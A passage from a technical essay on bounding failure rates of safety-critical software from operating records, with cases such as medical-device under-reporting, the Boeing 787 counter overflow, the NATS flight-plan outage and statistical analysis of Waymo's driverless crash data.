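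An assessor cannot estimate *r* from the record and has to look for failures elsewhere. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, started with hospitals instead of the FDA's files. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) describes a national survey about the most significant problems with ten types of device in 1984. Hospital staff reported nearly 1,200 problems, 99% of which had never reached the FDA.

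Hospitals did not report about half of the problems to any outside organisation. They reported less than half of the cases in which a patient had been injured. They made 83% of their outside reports orally, so most of these reports had no formal documentation. Hospitals were more likely to report a problem if the device was under warranty or if they blamed the manufacturer rather than the user. Car makers' warranty databases also miss many failures.

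With *r* at 0.01, the absence of FDA failure reports for a device would support a bound 100 times weaker than its operating hours suggest. The survey included minor problems, so the share of serious failures reported could have been different, though the injury figures give little reason to expect that it was much higher.

Data from MedSun, a hospital network the FDA created to overcome under-reporting, lead to a similar estimate. According to GAO, the FDA used to receive 0.045 reports per hospital, whereas MedSun's members each send about 7.5 a year. If the earlier figure is also annual and hospitals in both groups had problems equally often, ordinary hospitals reported about 0.6% of what MedSun's members report. Hospitals that join MedSun may be unusually conscientious, or may report smaller problems.

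From December 1984, a rule required manufacturers and importers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. In a later report, also called *Medical Devices*, GAO found that the FDA had received about 2,500 reports a year before the rule and about 18,000 afterwards. If the number of actual problems stayed the same and *r* had been 0.01, the rule raised *r* to about 0.07. An empty record would still have to be 14 times as long as the simple formula requires.

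The FDA's reporting rule was already in force when the Therac-25 injured its first patient, but it depended on manufacturers knowing about problems and reporting them. GAO (1989) found that only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, and manufacturers filed almost four times as many reports in the four years after as in the four years before. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* still concluded in 1997 that the system gave no early warning, because the FDA did not systematically make sure that anyone dealt with the problems.

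Late reports are still common. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined more than 4.4 million reports to the FDA from September 2019 to December 2022. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review, *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late*, 13.6% were late, and manufacturers submitted over two-thirds of those more than six months after learning of the event. Many other reports had missing or invalid dates. An assessor who counts failures up to today will therefore miss some recent ones, even if the manufacturer eventually reports them all. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance using data from routine health care, which would not depend on anyone choosing to file a report.

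Audits can recover some of what reporting misses. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1990) examined the complaint files of a company that made a home monitor for breathing pauses. The company documented 82 complaints between 1983 and 1989, and 70 of the files gave a patient's death as the reason for returning the device. An assessor can use such files to identify cases to investigate, though they do not establish that the monitor failed. A survey of hospitals can find problems that were never reported to the manufacturer, which an audit of its files would miss, but it cannot find failures that nobody noticed.

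### Failures recorded without their type

When the Therac-25 overdosed the patients in Tyler, it displayed "Malfunction 54". An AECL technician later testified that this code meant the dose was either too high or too low. A log of such codes could record every failure without showing which ones were dangerous.

Salako and Muhammad calculate how much this kind of gap matters for software that monitors an automated car and either allows each planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities, per decision, of a false alarm and a missed danger. The claim is that *P* + *Q* is below some bound *b*. Determining the type of failure takes work because, if the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to know whether the alarm was false.

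The assessor starts with 90% confidence that *P* + *Q* is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95% confidence in the bound *b*. Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference, so they look for the prior that gives the lowest confidence. This worst prior puts 90% of its weight on a good program that makes the observed record as unlikely as possible. The other 10% goes to a bad program that makes the record as likely as possible. If *L*(good) and *L*(bad) are the probabilities of the record under each, then

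confidence = 0.9 *L*(good) / (0.9 *L*(good) + 0.1 *L*(bad))

If the record contains no failures, its probability depends only on *P* + *Q*, so it doesn't matter whether the log distinguishes between types of failure. By this formula, ten billion decisions without a failure give a bound of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Salako and Muhammad then suppose that the monitor has reached 95% confidence for some bound and fails once. They calculate how many further decisions without a failure it needs to get back to 95%. These are the results when the failure comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions:

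| Does the log show the type of failure? | Assessor's belief about the lowest possible failure probability | Further decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| No | A limit on the total, or on each type | About 10¹⁰ |
| Yes | At least 10⁻¹⁵ for each type | About 10¹³ |
| Yes | A limit on the total only | No number is enough |

After such a long record, *b* is only slightly above 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the assessor knows only that a failure occurred, a good program could have produced it almost as easily as a bad one, so the failure has little effect on confidence. But the log may show that the failure was a false alarm. Under the worst prior, the good program can be one that almost never raises false alarms (10⁻¹⁵) and fails almost entirely by missing dangers, while the bad program's failures are nearly all false alarms. The bad program is then about 110,000 times as likely as the good one to raise a false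 alarm. If the assessor has set no lower limit for each type of failure, the good program might never raise false alarms, and a single one reduces confidence to zero.

An assessor with the coarse log may therefore choose the most pessimistic prior available and still reach an optimistic conclusion. The method guarantees the worst case only for the data and model the assessor supplies, and a model without failure types cannot represent these possibilities. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. This still gives zero confidence unless the assessor can justify a lower limit for each type.

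The thousandfold difference in the table is an extreme case, partly because it depends on the limit of 10⁻¹⁵, which is hard to justify from evidence. With a limit of 10⁻¹¹ for each type, the same formula requires about 3 × 10¹² further decisions instead of 10¹³. The difference is also much smaller for shorter records. It is about threefold if the failure comes after ten billion decisions. Salako and Muhammad describe their targets as illustrative and do not derive them from an ASIL. They also assume that the log contains every failure with the correct label, so an incomplete log would need the correction for *r* as well.

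They also test the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. If the assessor has some doubt about this, confidence rises at first as the monitor runs without failure, but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may only mean that driving conditions stayed easy.

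## Adding up hours from many identical copies

A single copy of a product rarely runs long enough to support a useful bound, so suppliers add up the hours of every copy in service, as car makers do to reach a billion hours. The Poisson model allows this. If a copy fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for *t*₁ hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*₁). For independent copies these probabilities multiply:

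e^(−λ*t*₁) × e^(−λ*t*₂) × … = e^(−λ(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + …))

Only the total operating hours matter, so a thousand copies that each run for 1,000 hours provide the same evidence as one copy that runs for a million. This assumes that every copy has the same failure rate, that the rate doesn't change as a copy accumulates hours, and that the copies fail independently.

If the failure rate differs between sites, a failure-free record bounds only the average rate. Suppose 1,000 sites each run one copy for a year without a failure. At 95% confidence, the average rate is at most 3.0/8.76 million, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the same record could also occur if 999 of the sites had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The pooled figure would mislead a buyer whose plant resembles that one site.

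### A fault that took 248 days to appear

In 2015 the FAA issued an urgent directive about the Boeing 787, which it published in the Federal Register (2015). The aircraft has four main generator control units, one for each generator mounted on the engines. A software counter in each unit overflows after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then goes into a failsafe mode. If the four units were switched on together, they go into this mode together, and the aircraft loses all its alternating current, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA warned that the pilots could lose control of the aircraft. (A signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second would overflow after 248.6 days.)

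Boeing found the fault in laboratory testing, and a large fleet might never have revealed it. Suppose 300 aircraft stayed powered for ten years, except that maintenance staff switched each one off at least every 120 days. Together they would accumulate about 26 million hours without this failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Yet any aircraft left on for 248 days would certainly fail this way. The bound assumes a constant failure rate, but the rate is zero until the counter overflows, and adding more short runs does not correct that error.

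An assessor can guard against this by asking for the length of each uninterrupted run as well as the total. A claim about how an item behaves after 200 days needs evidence from runs that lasted at least 200 days. If the record has none, the user can keep each new run no longer than the longest one on record. The FAA took a similar approach when it required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this interim measure with a requirement to install new software.

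### Fifteen million flight plans

The copies on the 787 could fail together because they had been running for the same length of time. Copies can also fail together because they receive the same input, as happened in UK air traffic control on 28 August 2023.

NATS, the company that controls en-route flights over the UK, uses software to extract the UK part of each flight plan. That morning the software received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The European flight planning system had added extra waypoints to the airline's original list. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the software took the correct exit point from the longer list and looked for it in the original list, but it wasn't there. The next waypoint was missing too. The one after that was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The software found DVL in the original list, but there it meant Devil's Lake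 in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached the UK.

Because the flight now appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it, the software shut down to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup system took over, applied the same logic to the same plan and also shut down, less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

NATS found that the shutdown caused no safety incidents, but the disruption was severe. The UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), appointed an independent panel to investigate. According to the resulting *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software typically handles 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

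The software had come into use in September 2018 and, according to NATS, had processed over 15 million plans. Before the failure, that record supported a 95% bound of 3.0/15 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per plan. At the software's average of about 350 plans an hour, that bound allowed a shutdown about once every 20 months. With the failure included, the bound rises to 3.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Even this calculation gives the software too much credit. NATS discovered in 2024 that the original 2018 version would have passed the problem plan to staff and carried on. That version contained a check for nonsensical routes, which the supplier left out when it rewrote the relevant code in 2021. If plans had arrived at a steady rate, the rewritten version would have processed between 5 and 8 million of them before it failed, depending on when in 2021 it entered service. The bound for that version would then be between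 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷. The rewritten version had also passed acceptance tests with more than 400,000 plans, but these alone would support a bound of only 7.5 × 10⁻⁶.

NATS still quotes 15 million flight plans because, it says, the earlier versions never received the problem plan. That bears on how rare such plans are, but it doesn't add to the rewritten software's operating experience. The absence of earlier shutdowns is also weak evidence that no similar plan arrived before 2021, because the software used then would have handled one without shutting down.

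As on Ariane 5, the backup ran the same code and added almost no protection against this kind of failure.

### Uses that come in groups

Airlines fly the same routes repeatedly, so many of the 15 million plans must have been similar. The CAA's panel points out that the route from Los Angeles to Paris was nominally the same each time, although the exact track varied. Similar plans provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

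Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. Suppose that uses come in groups of *m*, and that the outcomes of any two uses in the same group have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, the variance of the number of failures in a group is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ²

For independent uses it would be *m*σ². The ratio of the two is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, and the analyst divides the number of uses by this factor. For ten million failure-free uses in groups of 1,000, the results are:

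| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent uses | 95% bound per use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 5.0 million | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.01 | 0.91 million | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 99,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the evidence by a factor of 11. If failures happen only in a few groups, ρ is roughly the proportion of uses that fail in an affected group. An affected group would then average about ten failures in its 1,000 uses and would almost certainly have at least one. The record therefore amounts to 10,000 unaffected groups. This limits the proportion of affected groups to 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the probability of failure per use to 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the figure in the table.

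A record without failures contains no information about ρ, because it does not show whether failures would cluster. The analyst has to justify a value from other evidence, such as the failures of earlier versions. If that is impossible, the cautious choice is to count each group as a single use. The correction is likely to be large when many copies receive nearly the same input, as copies of one AI model may.

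### Rare faults in large fleets

A large fleet also exposes rare faults sooner, such as those in Adams's IBM data that each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of running. A company with one system would have a 0.2% chance of seeing a particular one of these faults in ten years. If 10,000 copies were in use, that fault would appear somewhere about every six months, with a 63% chance of appearing in the first half-year and a 98% chance within two years. After the first failure, the supplier could repair all 10,000 copies.

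*Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) derives the bound behind Bishop's rescaling method, which applies when the supplier removes each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

A fault that causes failures at rate λ has a probability e^(−λ*T*) of remaining undetected after *T* hours. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is therefore

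λe^(−λ*T*)

The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λ*T*)e^(−λ*T*), which is zero when λ = 1/*T*. Substituting this value gives a maximum of 1/(e*T*). Faults with higher or lower rates contribute less:

| Rate of the fault | Chance that it is still there after *T* hours | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/*T* | 90% | 0.09/*T* |
| 1/*T* | 37% | 0.37/*T* |
| 4/*T* | 2% | 0.07/*T* |

Since no fault can contribute more than 1/(e*T*), the expected failure rate of a program with *N* faults is at most

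*N*/(e*T*)

For a program with ten faults and 1,000 copies that each run for a year, the bound is 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The analyst does not need to know how often each fault causes a failure, and failures during operation do not reset the count. But reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour would still take up to 3.7 billion hours, so ultra-high reliability is still hard to demonstrate with this method.

The bound is an average over possible outcomes. A single fault with the worst possible rate has a 37% chance of still being present, which makes the true failure rate 1/*T*, nearly three times the bound, and a 63% chance of being gone, which makes the rate zero.

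The result also depends on *N*, which nobody can determine from the operating record. With one fault initially, the program has at least a 75% chance of running for another *T* hours without a failure, but with five faults that minimum falls to 24%. The even-chance rule from Littlewood and Strigini gives 50% after *T* hours without a failure. If development evidence supports a 90% probability that the program has no faults and the only alternative is one fault, the minimum rises to 97.5%, and it never falls below 90%, however long the program runs.

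Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* obtains a less pessimistic bound by assuming that fault rates follow a log-normal distribution. Both methods are for faults that appear at random. The fault in the 787's generator control units would violate the assumption of a constant rate, and millions of hours of short runs would not remove it.

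Perfect repair is another strong assumption. If each fault causes *d* failures before the supplier corrects it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*). This bound allows for slow diagnosis, but not for repairs that introduce new faults. Restarting the count after each repair, as Littlewood advises, avoids that problem but discards all the earlier evidence.

### Repairing the fleet

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, uses the same idea to question the need for ultra-reliable software. He calculates that if each aircraft had 100 critical systems, and each failed catastrophically at the rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour that testing can demonstrate, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number of airliner accidents from all causes was about 40. Bishop wants to be able to account for some of this difference before an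 aircraft enters service, and his argument relies on protection outside the software, such as standby systems and pilots, and on suppliers correcting faults after they appear.

Let *p*(fix) be the probability that engineers diagnose and correctly repair a fault after any one failure. The fault then causes 1/*p*(fix) failures on average before they remove it. If each failure leads to an accident with probability *p*(acc), the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

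*N* × *p*(acc) / *p*(fix)

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A fault that is triggered often causes its failures sooner but does not cause more of them, provided that the whole fleet is grounded after each failure until engineers have attempted a repair. In Bishop's avionics example, there is one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected totals for the fleet are ten failures and 0.01 accidents.

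Airlines would rarely ground a whole fleet for this long, so Bishop also calculates the effect of continuing to fly. He assumes that the manufacturer sells ten units a month for five years and that each is in use 60% of the time. With these assumptions and a three-month delay for each repair, his formulas give:

| Failures per hour | Expected accidents in five years without repair | Upper limit with repair |
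|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 7.9 | 0.058 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.79 | 0.021 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.079 | 0.013 |

When faults are repaired, making the software 100 times more reliable reduces the limit on accidents by a factor of only about four. Bishop concludes that once software has reached a modest reliability that testers can demonstrate, further improvement makes little difference to the total number of accidents.

He reports an average accident rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for the middle row, close to the aviation target of 10⁻⁹. That figure is based on 16 million operating hours, but his own formula for the growing fleet gives 7.9 million. The average should therefore be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is still nearly 40 times lower than the rate without repair.

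Bishop allows for failed repairs but assumes that repairs never introduce new faults. A few new faults would not invalidate the argument. If each successful repair introduced 0.1 new dangerous faults on average, and these were no worse than the old ones, the expected number of accidents would rise by about 11%. The argument is more vulnerable to failures that nobody diagnoses, like the early Therac-25 overdoses.

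The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. At the start of the middle case, before any repair, the accident rate may be 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the target. Without any repairs, the expected number of accidents would reach the upper limit of 0.021 in the fleet's first ten months, so passengers in those months could bear most of the risk. Bishop acknowledges this problem, and wrote in 2013 that regulators and safety standards did not accept such arguments. He thought they might accept one to support a claim that the critical software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

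That 98% depends on the assumption that only one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. A fault that disables every generator on an aircraft at once leaves the crew with far fewer backups. If one such failure in ten caused an accident, the limit in the middle row would be about two accidents instead of 0.021. An assessor who accepts Bishop's argument therefore needs good evidence about what happens after the software fails, and the software's failure-free hours cannot provide it.

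## Driverless cars and prior evidence

Driverless cars probably have the largest public operating history of any safety-critical system built on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Engineers cannot check such software against a detailed specification in the usual way, so the miles it has driven matter more. The human safety record is also a target that a large fleet can approach. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles an hour. This is about 300 times the rate aviation allows for catastrophic failures.

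In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match this rate. If there were no deaths, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. RAND estimated that showing a rate 20% better than the human one, from a record that includes deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

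### Injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the differences and percentages it published.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
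|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 serious crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the overall difference, but it could explain the result in a single city such as Atlanta, where Waymo had no serious crashes. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet with the human rate would have had a 15% chance of none.

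Waymo's own researchers did the peer-reviewed work behind these comparisons. This work includes *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covers 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, reached similar results independently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

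Waymo's 82% reduction depends partly on an adjustment to the human injury rate, which Waymo raises because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo's cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that nobody was inside the car in 52% of driverless crashes. Crashes of human-driven vehicles were much more likely to involve an injury, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to the empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by just as much. This is good support for the overall result, but the exact size of the injury reduction remains uncertain.

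A crash also does not necessarily mean that the software failed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions. Jang found that in the more severe front-to-rear crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Waymo counts every crash in which another road user touches its moving or waiting car, regardless of fault. This suits a comparison with human drivers, but the total is a poor measure of how often the software makes a dangerous mistake.

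### Deaths

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's record would fall just short of RAND's requirement of 275 million miles. That requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 710 million with three.

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. Its category of serious crashes includes deaths, but the upper bound on the rate of serious crashes, 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, is higher than the human death rate.

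The fall in injuries makes a similar fall in deaths plausible but does not establish it. Software could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that causes a fatal one. The injury comparison also excludes motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little and where crashes happen at higher speeds.

RAND's national average is a rough standard for city taxis because it includes every kind of road and divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles. A two-car crash therefore adds to the human total once, although each car's owner would count it. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that compares its own rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes will look worse than it is.

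The cause of a death may also be hard to classify. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Under Waymo's rule, the crash would count against its fleet if the Waymo was in traffic rather than parked. An assessor looking for software failures would first have to establish whether the Waymo could have avoided him.

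### Using the assessor's prior confidence

RAND's formula uses only the miles driven, whereas conservative Bayesian inference also uses the assessor's justified prior beliefs. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states a probability θ that the death rate per mile, *x*, is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor then works out how confident to be, after *n* miles without a death, that *x* is no higher than a less demanding bound *p*.

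Zhao and colleagues prove which of the priors consistent with this statement gives the lowest confidence. A clean record is least likely for a good car if its rate is as high as the goal allows, so the worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. The remaining 1 − θ belongs to cars that miss the goal. A clean record casts least doubt on a car that fails the claim if its rate is only just above *p*, so the worst prior puts all the remaining probability there. Bayes' theorem then gives

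confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

Setting the confidence to *C* and solving for the number of miles gives

*n* ≈ [ln(*C*/(1 − *C*)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (*p* − ε)

If the assessor is 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻¹⁰ per mile and wants 95% confidence in a bound of 10⁻⁸, slightly better than human drivers, the required distance is (ln 19 − ln 9) / (9.9 × 10⁻⁹), or about 75 million miles, compared with 300 million under the classical formula.

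The reduction depends on θ. The table also includes the case of a single death, for which the method uses a different worst-case prior.

| Prior confidence θ in the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million | 2.1 billion |
| 50% | 297 million | 1.9 billion |
| 80% | 157 million | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 75 million | 1.7 billion |
| 95% | 0 | 1.6 billion |

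If the assessor is initially 50% confident that the car meets the goal, the method requires almost exactly as many miles as the classical formula. It requires more if the assessor is less confident than that. An assessor who starts at 95% already has the required confidence before the car is driven.

The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however far the cars drive, because the assessor has given no reason to believe such a claim. Claims only slightly weaker than the goal also require many miles of driving. A bound of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, for example, would take 75 billion miles, nearly three times the classical requirement.

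### Where the 90% could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation and on verification of the car's safety subsystems. A driverless car may have a separate monitor that brings it to a safe stop when the main software makes a dangerous mistake. If the monitor is simple and contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by established methods. The assessor could then estimate θ from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults, and lower the estimate to allow for doubts about the data.

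A goal of 10⁻¹⁰ means one death in 10 billion miles. No driverless fleet has come close to that distance, so nobody can count how many earlier designs met the goal. The assessor would need evidence that the monitor is free of relevant faults and that it can handle whatever the main software does. Zhao and colleagues point out that the monitor's ability to handle the main software changes over time, because each update to that software changes the mistakes that reach the monitor.

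Simulation can help with known dangers. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is relevant evidence about deaths, and gathering it did not require waiting for more of them. But the sample includes only crashes that humans had, so it leaves out any that only a machine would cause.

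An unjustified θ leaves the assessor much too confident. After 75 million miles without a death, an assessor who should have started from 50% can justify only 68% confidence in the 10⁻⁸ bound, and one who should have started from 10% can justify only 19%. The miles would do little to reveal the error, since a car with a rate of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car with three times that rate has about a 10% chance. The method keeps the assessor from adding assumptions by accident, but someone still has to justify the 90% starting confidence.

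### After a death

A death after 75 million miles would reduce confidence in the bound from 95% to about two in a million. As with the false alarm in the earlier example of a car's monitoring software, this happens because the worst prior now puts the whole 90% at the lowest rate the assessor allows. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ because a burst tyre or similar breakdown could kill someone even if the software were perfect.

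This is why θ makes so little difference to the last column of the table, and the floor matters more. If accident statistics could justify a floor of 10⁻¹¹, the assessor would need about 770 million miles instead of 1.7 billion, compared with 474 million under the classical formula. An assessor who expects a death eventually should therefore collect evidence for the floor as well as for the goal.

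Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method in two ways. The assessor can state probabilities for any number of failure-rate ranges, and the method gives the lowest possible chance that the software will complete a given amount of future use without failing. Regulators and passengers may find this more useful than a bound on the failure rate. With the beliefs from the worked example and 75 million clean miles, their formula gives at least a 97% chance of another 75 million miles without a death. The even-chance rule, which starts from no useful prior belief, gives 50%.

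If a failure has occurred, two ranges are not enough. Without a lower bound on the failure rate, the guaranteed chance is zero. To get a useful answer, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, and engineers rarely set out to collect such evidence.

Salako and Muhammad also show how much a complete prior can reduce the testing required without the assessor noticing. Suppose an assessor wants 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands. With a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only what that prior implies about three ranges of failure probability, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the requirement rises to 46,861. With one failure, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. The extra demands make up for dropping the rest of the prior, which the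 assessor may have chosen only because it made the mathematics easy.

The worst prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that gives a cautious estimate of the expected failure rate can give an optimistic estimate of confidence in a bound, and vice versa. An assessor therefore has to repeat the calculation for each claim instead of reusing one "pessimistic" prior.

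### New software versions

All these formulas assume that the car stays the same, but Waymo combines the miles driven with all its software releases. Waymo's justification is that its published comparison measures how the whole service affects road safety. It relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, to decide whether to release new software. Waymo therefore does not use its 271 million miles as a proven-in-use argument for the next version.

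A single version can quickly build up its own injury record. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so it added roughly 50 million in the next three months. If a version drove that far with one serious crash, the 95% upper bound would be 0.09 serious crashes per million miles, less than half the human rate. At the same pace, a version would need 16 months without an update or a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles.

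An assessor can carry over some credit from an older version to a new one, using the calculation that Zhao and colleagues apply to a move between cities. With the figures from that example, the new version would need about five more weeks of driving at Waymo's recent pace if the assessor is 99% sure that it is no worse than the old one, and ten months if the assessor is 80% sure.

Driving the old version for more miles does not solve this. By the same formula, the requirement at 80% confidence never falls below about 160 million miles, and it eventually rises again as the old version's record grows. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version was almost perfect, but it leaves the assessor's 20% doubt that the new version is worse. Evidence about the change itself, such as tests that compare both versions in the same situations, would help more.

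### Why falling takeover rates are weak evidence

Companies first test driverless cars with safety drivers, who take over when necessary, and each takeover is called a disengagement. California has required companies testing there to report disengagements, which are much more common than serious crashes and so seem to offer a quick measure of progress. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's reports. They checked the models' forecasts against later data and corrected for past errors. The corrected forecasts were useful for planning tests, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as evidence of safety.

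A disengagement depends on the driver as well as the car. Sometimes the car detects a problem and hands over control, and sometimes the driver steps in unprompted. Nervous drivers take over when there is no danger, while inattentive ones miss real dangers that happen to end harmlessly. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch it less. If drivers who used to catch 90% of dangerous situations now catch 45%, disengagements halve even if the car has not changed. A company that wants a better figure can also encourage its drivers to take over less often.

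The other reason is that the latest update may have made the car worse, and nobody can tell this from data on earlier versions. Littlewood gave the same reason for distrusting debugging records.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that such forecasts could help justify the prior confidence θ. Analysts would first have to remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangerous situations that nobody noticed. They would also have to show that the model's 99% confidence statements had been right about 99% of the time, which researchers have rarely tested.

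### Crash reports and missing miles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The agency introduced this requirement mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. Companies do not have to report how far their cars drive, or how much of that distance is driverless. Only Waymo publishes this voluntarily, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect data on both engine shutdowns and engine-hours before they let an airliner fly far from an airport.

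The crash counts are also hard to use by themselves. Until a change in 2025, companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside on the way into a car park, so a fall in reported crashes after 2025 could reflect the new rule rather than safer cars. IIHS judged that people would have reported to the police only 22% of the 736 relevant crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and read the crash descriptions to decide which crashes to count. IIHS considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

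Jang analyzed the same federal data and found that companies record driverless operation differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only crashes marked "None" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 from Waymo and one from another company.

The written descriptions often leave out important facts. Jang found that the company's description did not mention an airbag deployment in 20 of the 112 crashes where a data field recorded one. Descriptions also omitted the police in 237 of the 512 crashes where another field named a police agency. These facts are still in the database, but anyone who classifies crashes from the descriptions alone will miss them. An AI model that read only the descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in seven of the 26 crashes where the damage showed that it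 was.

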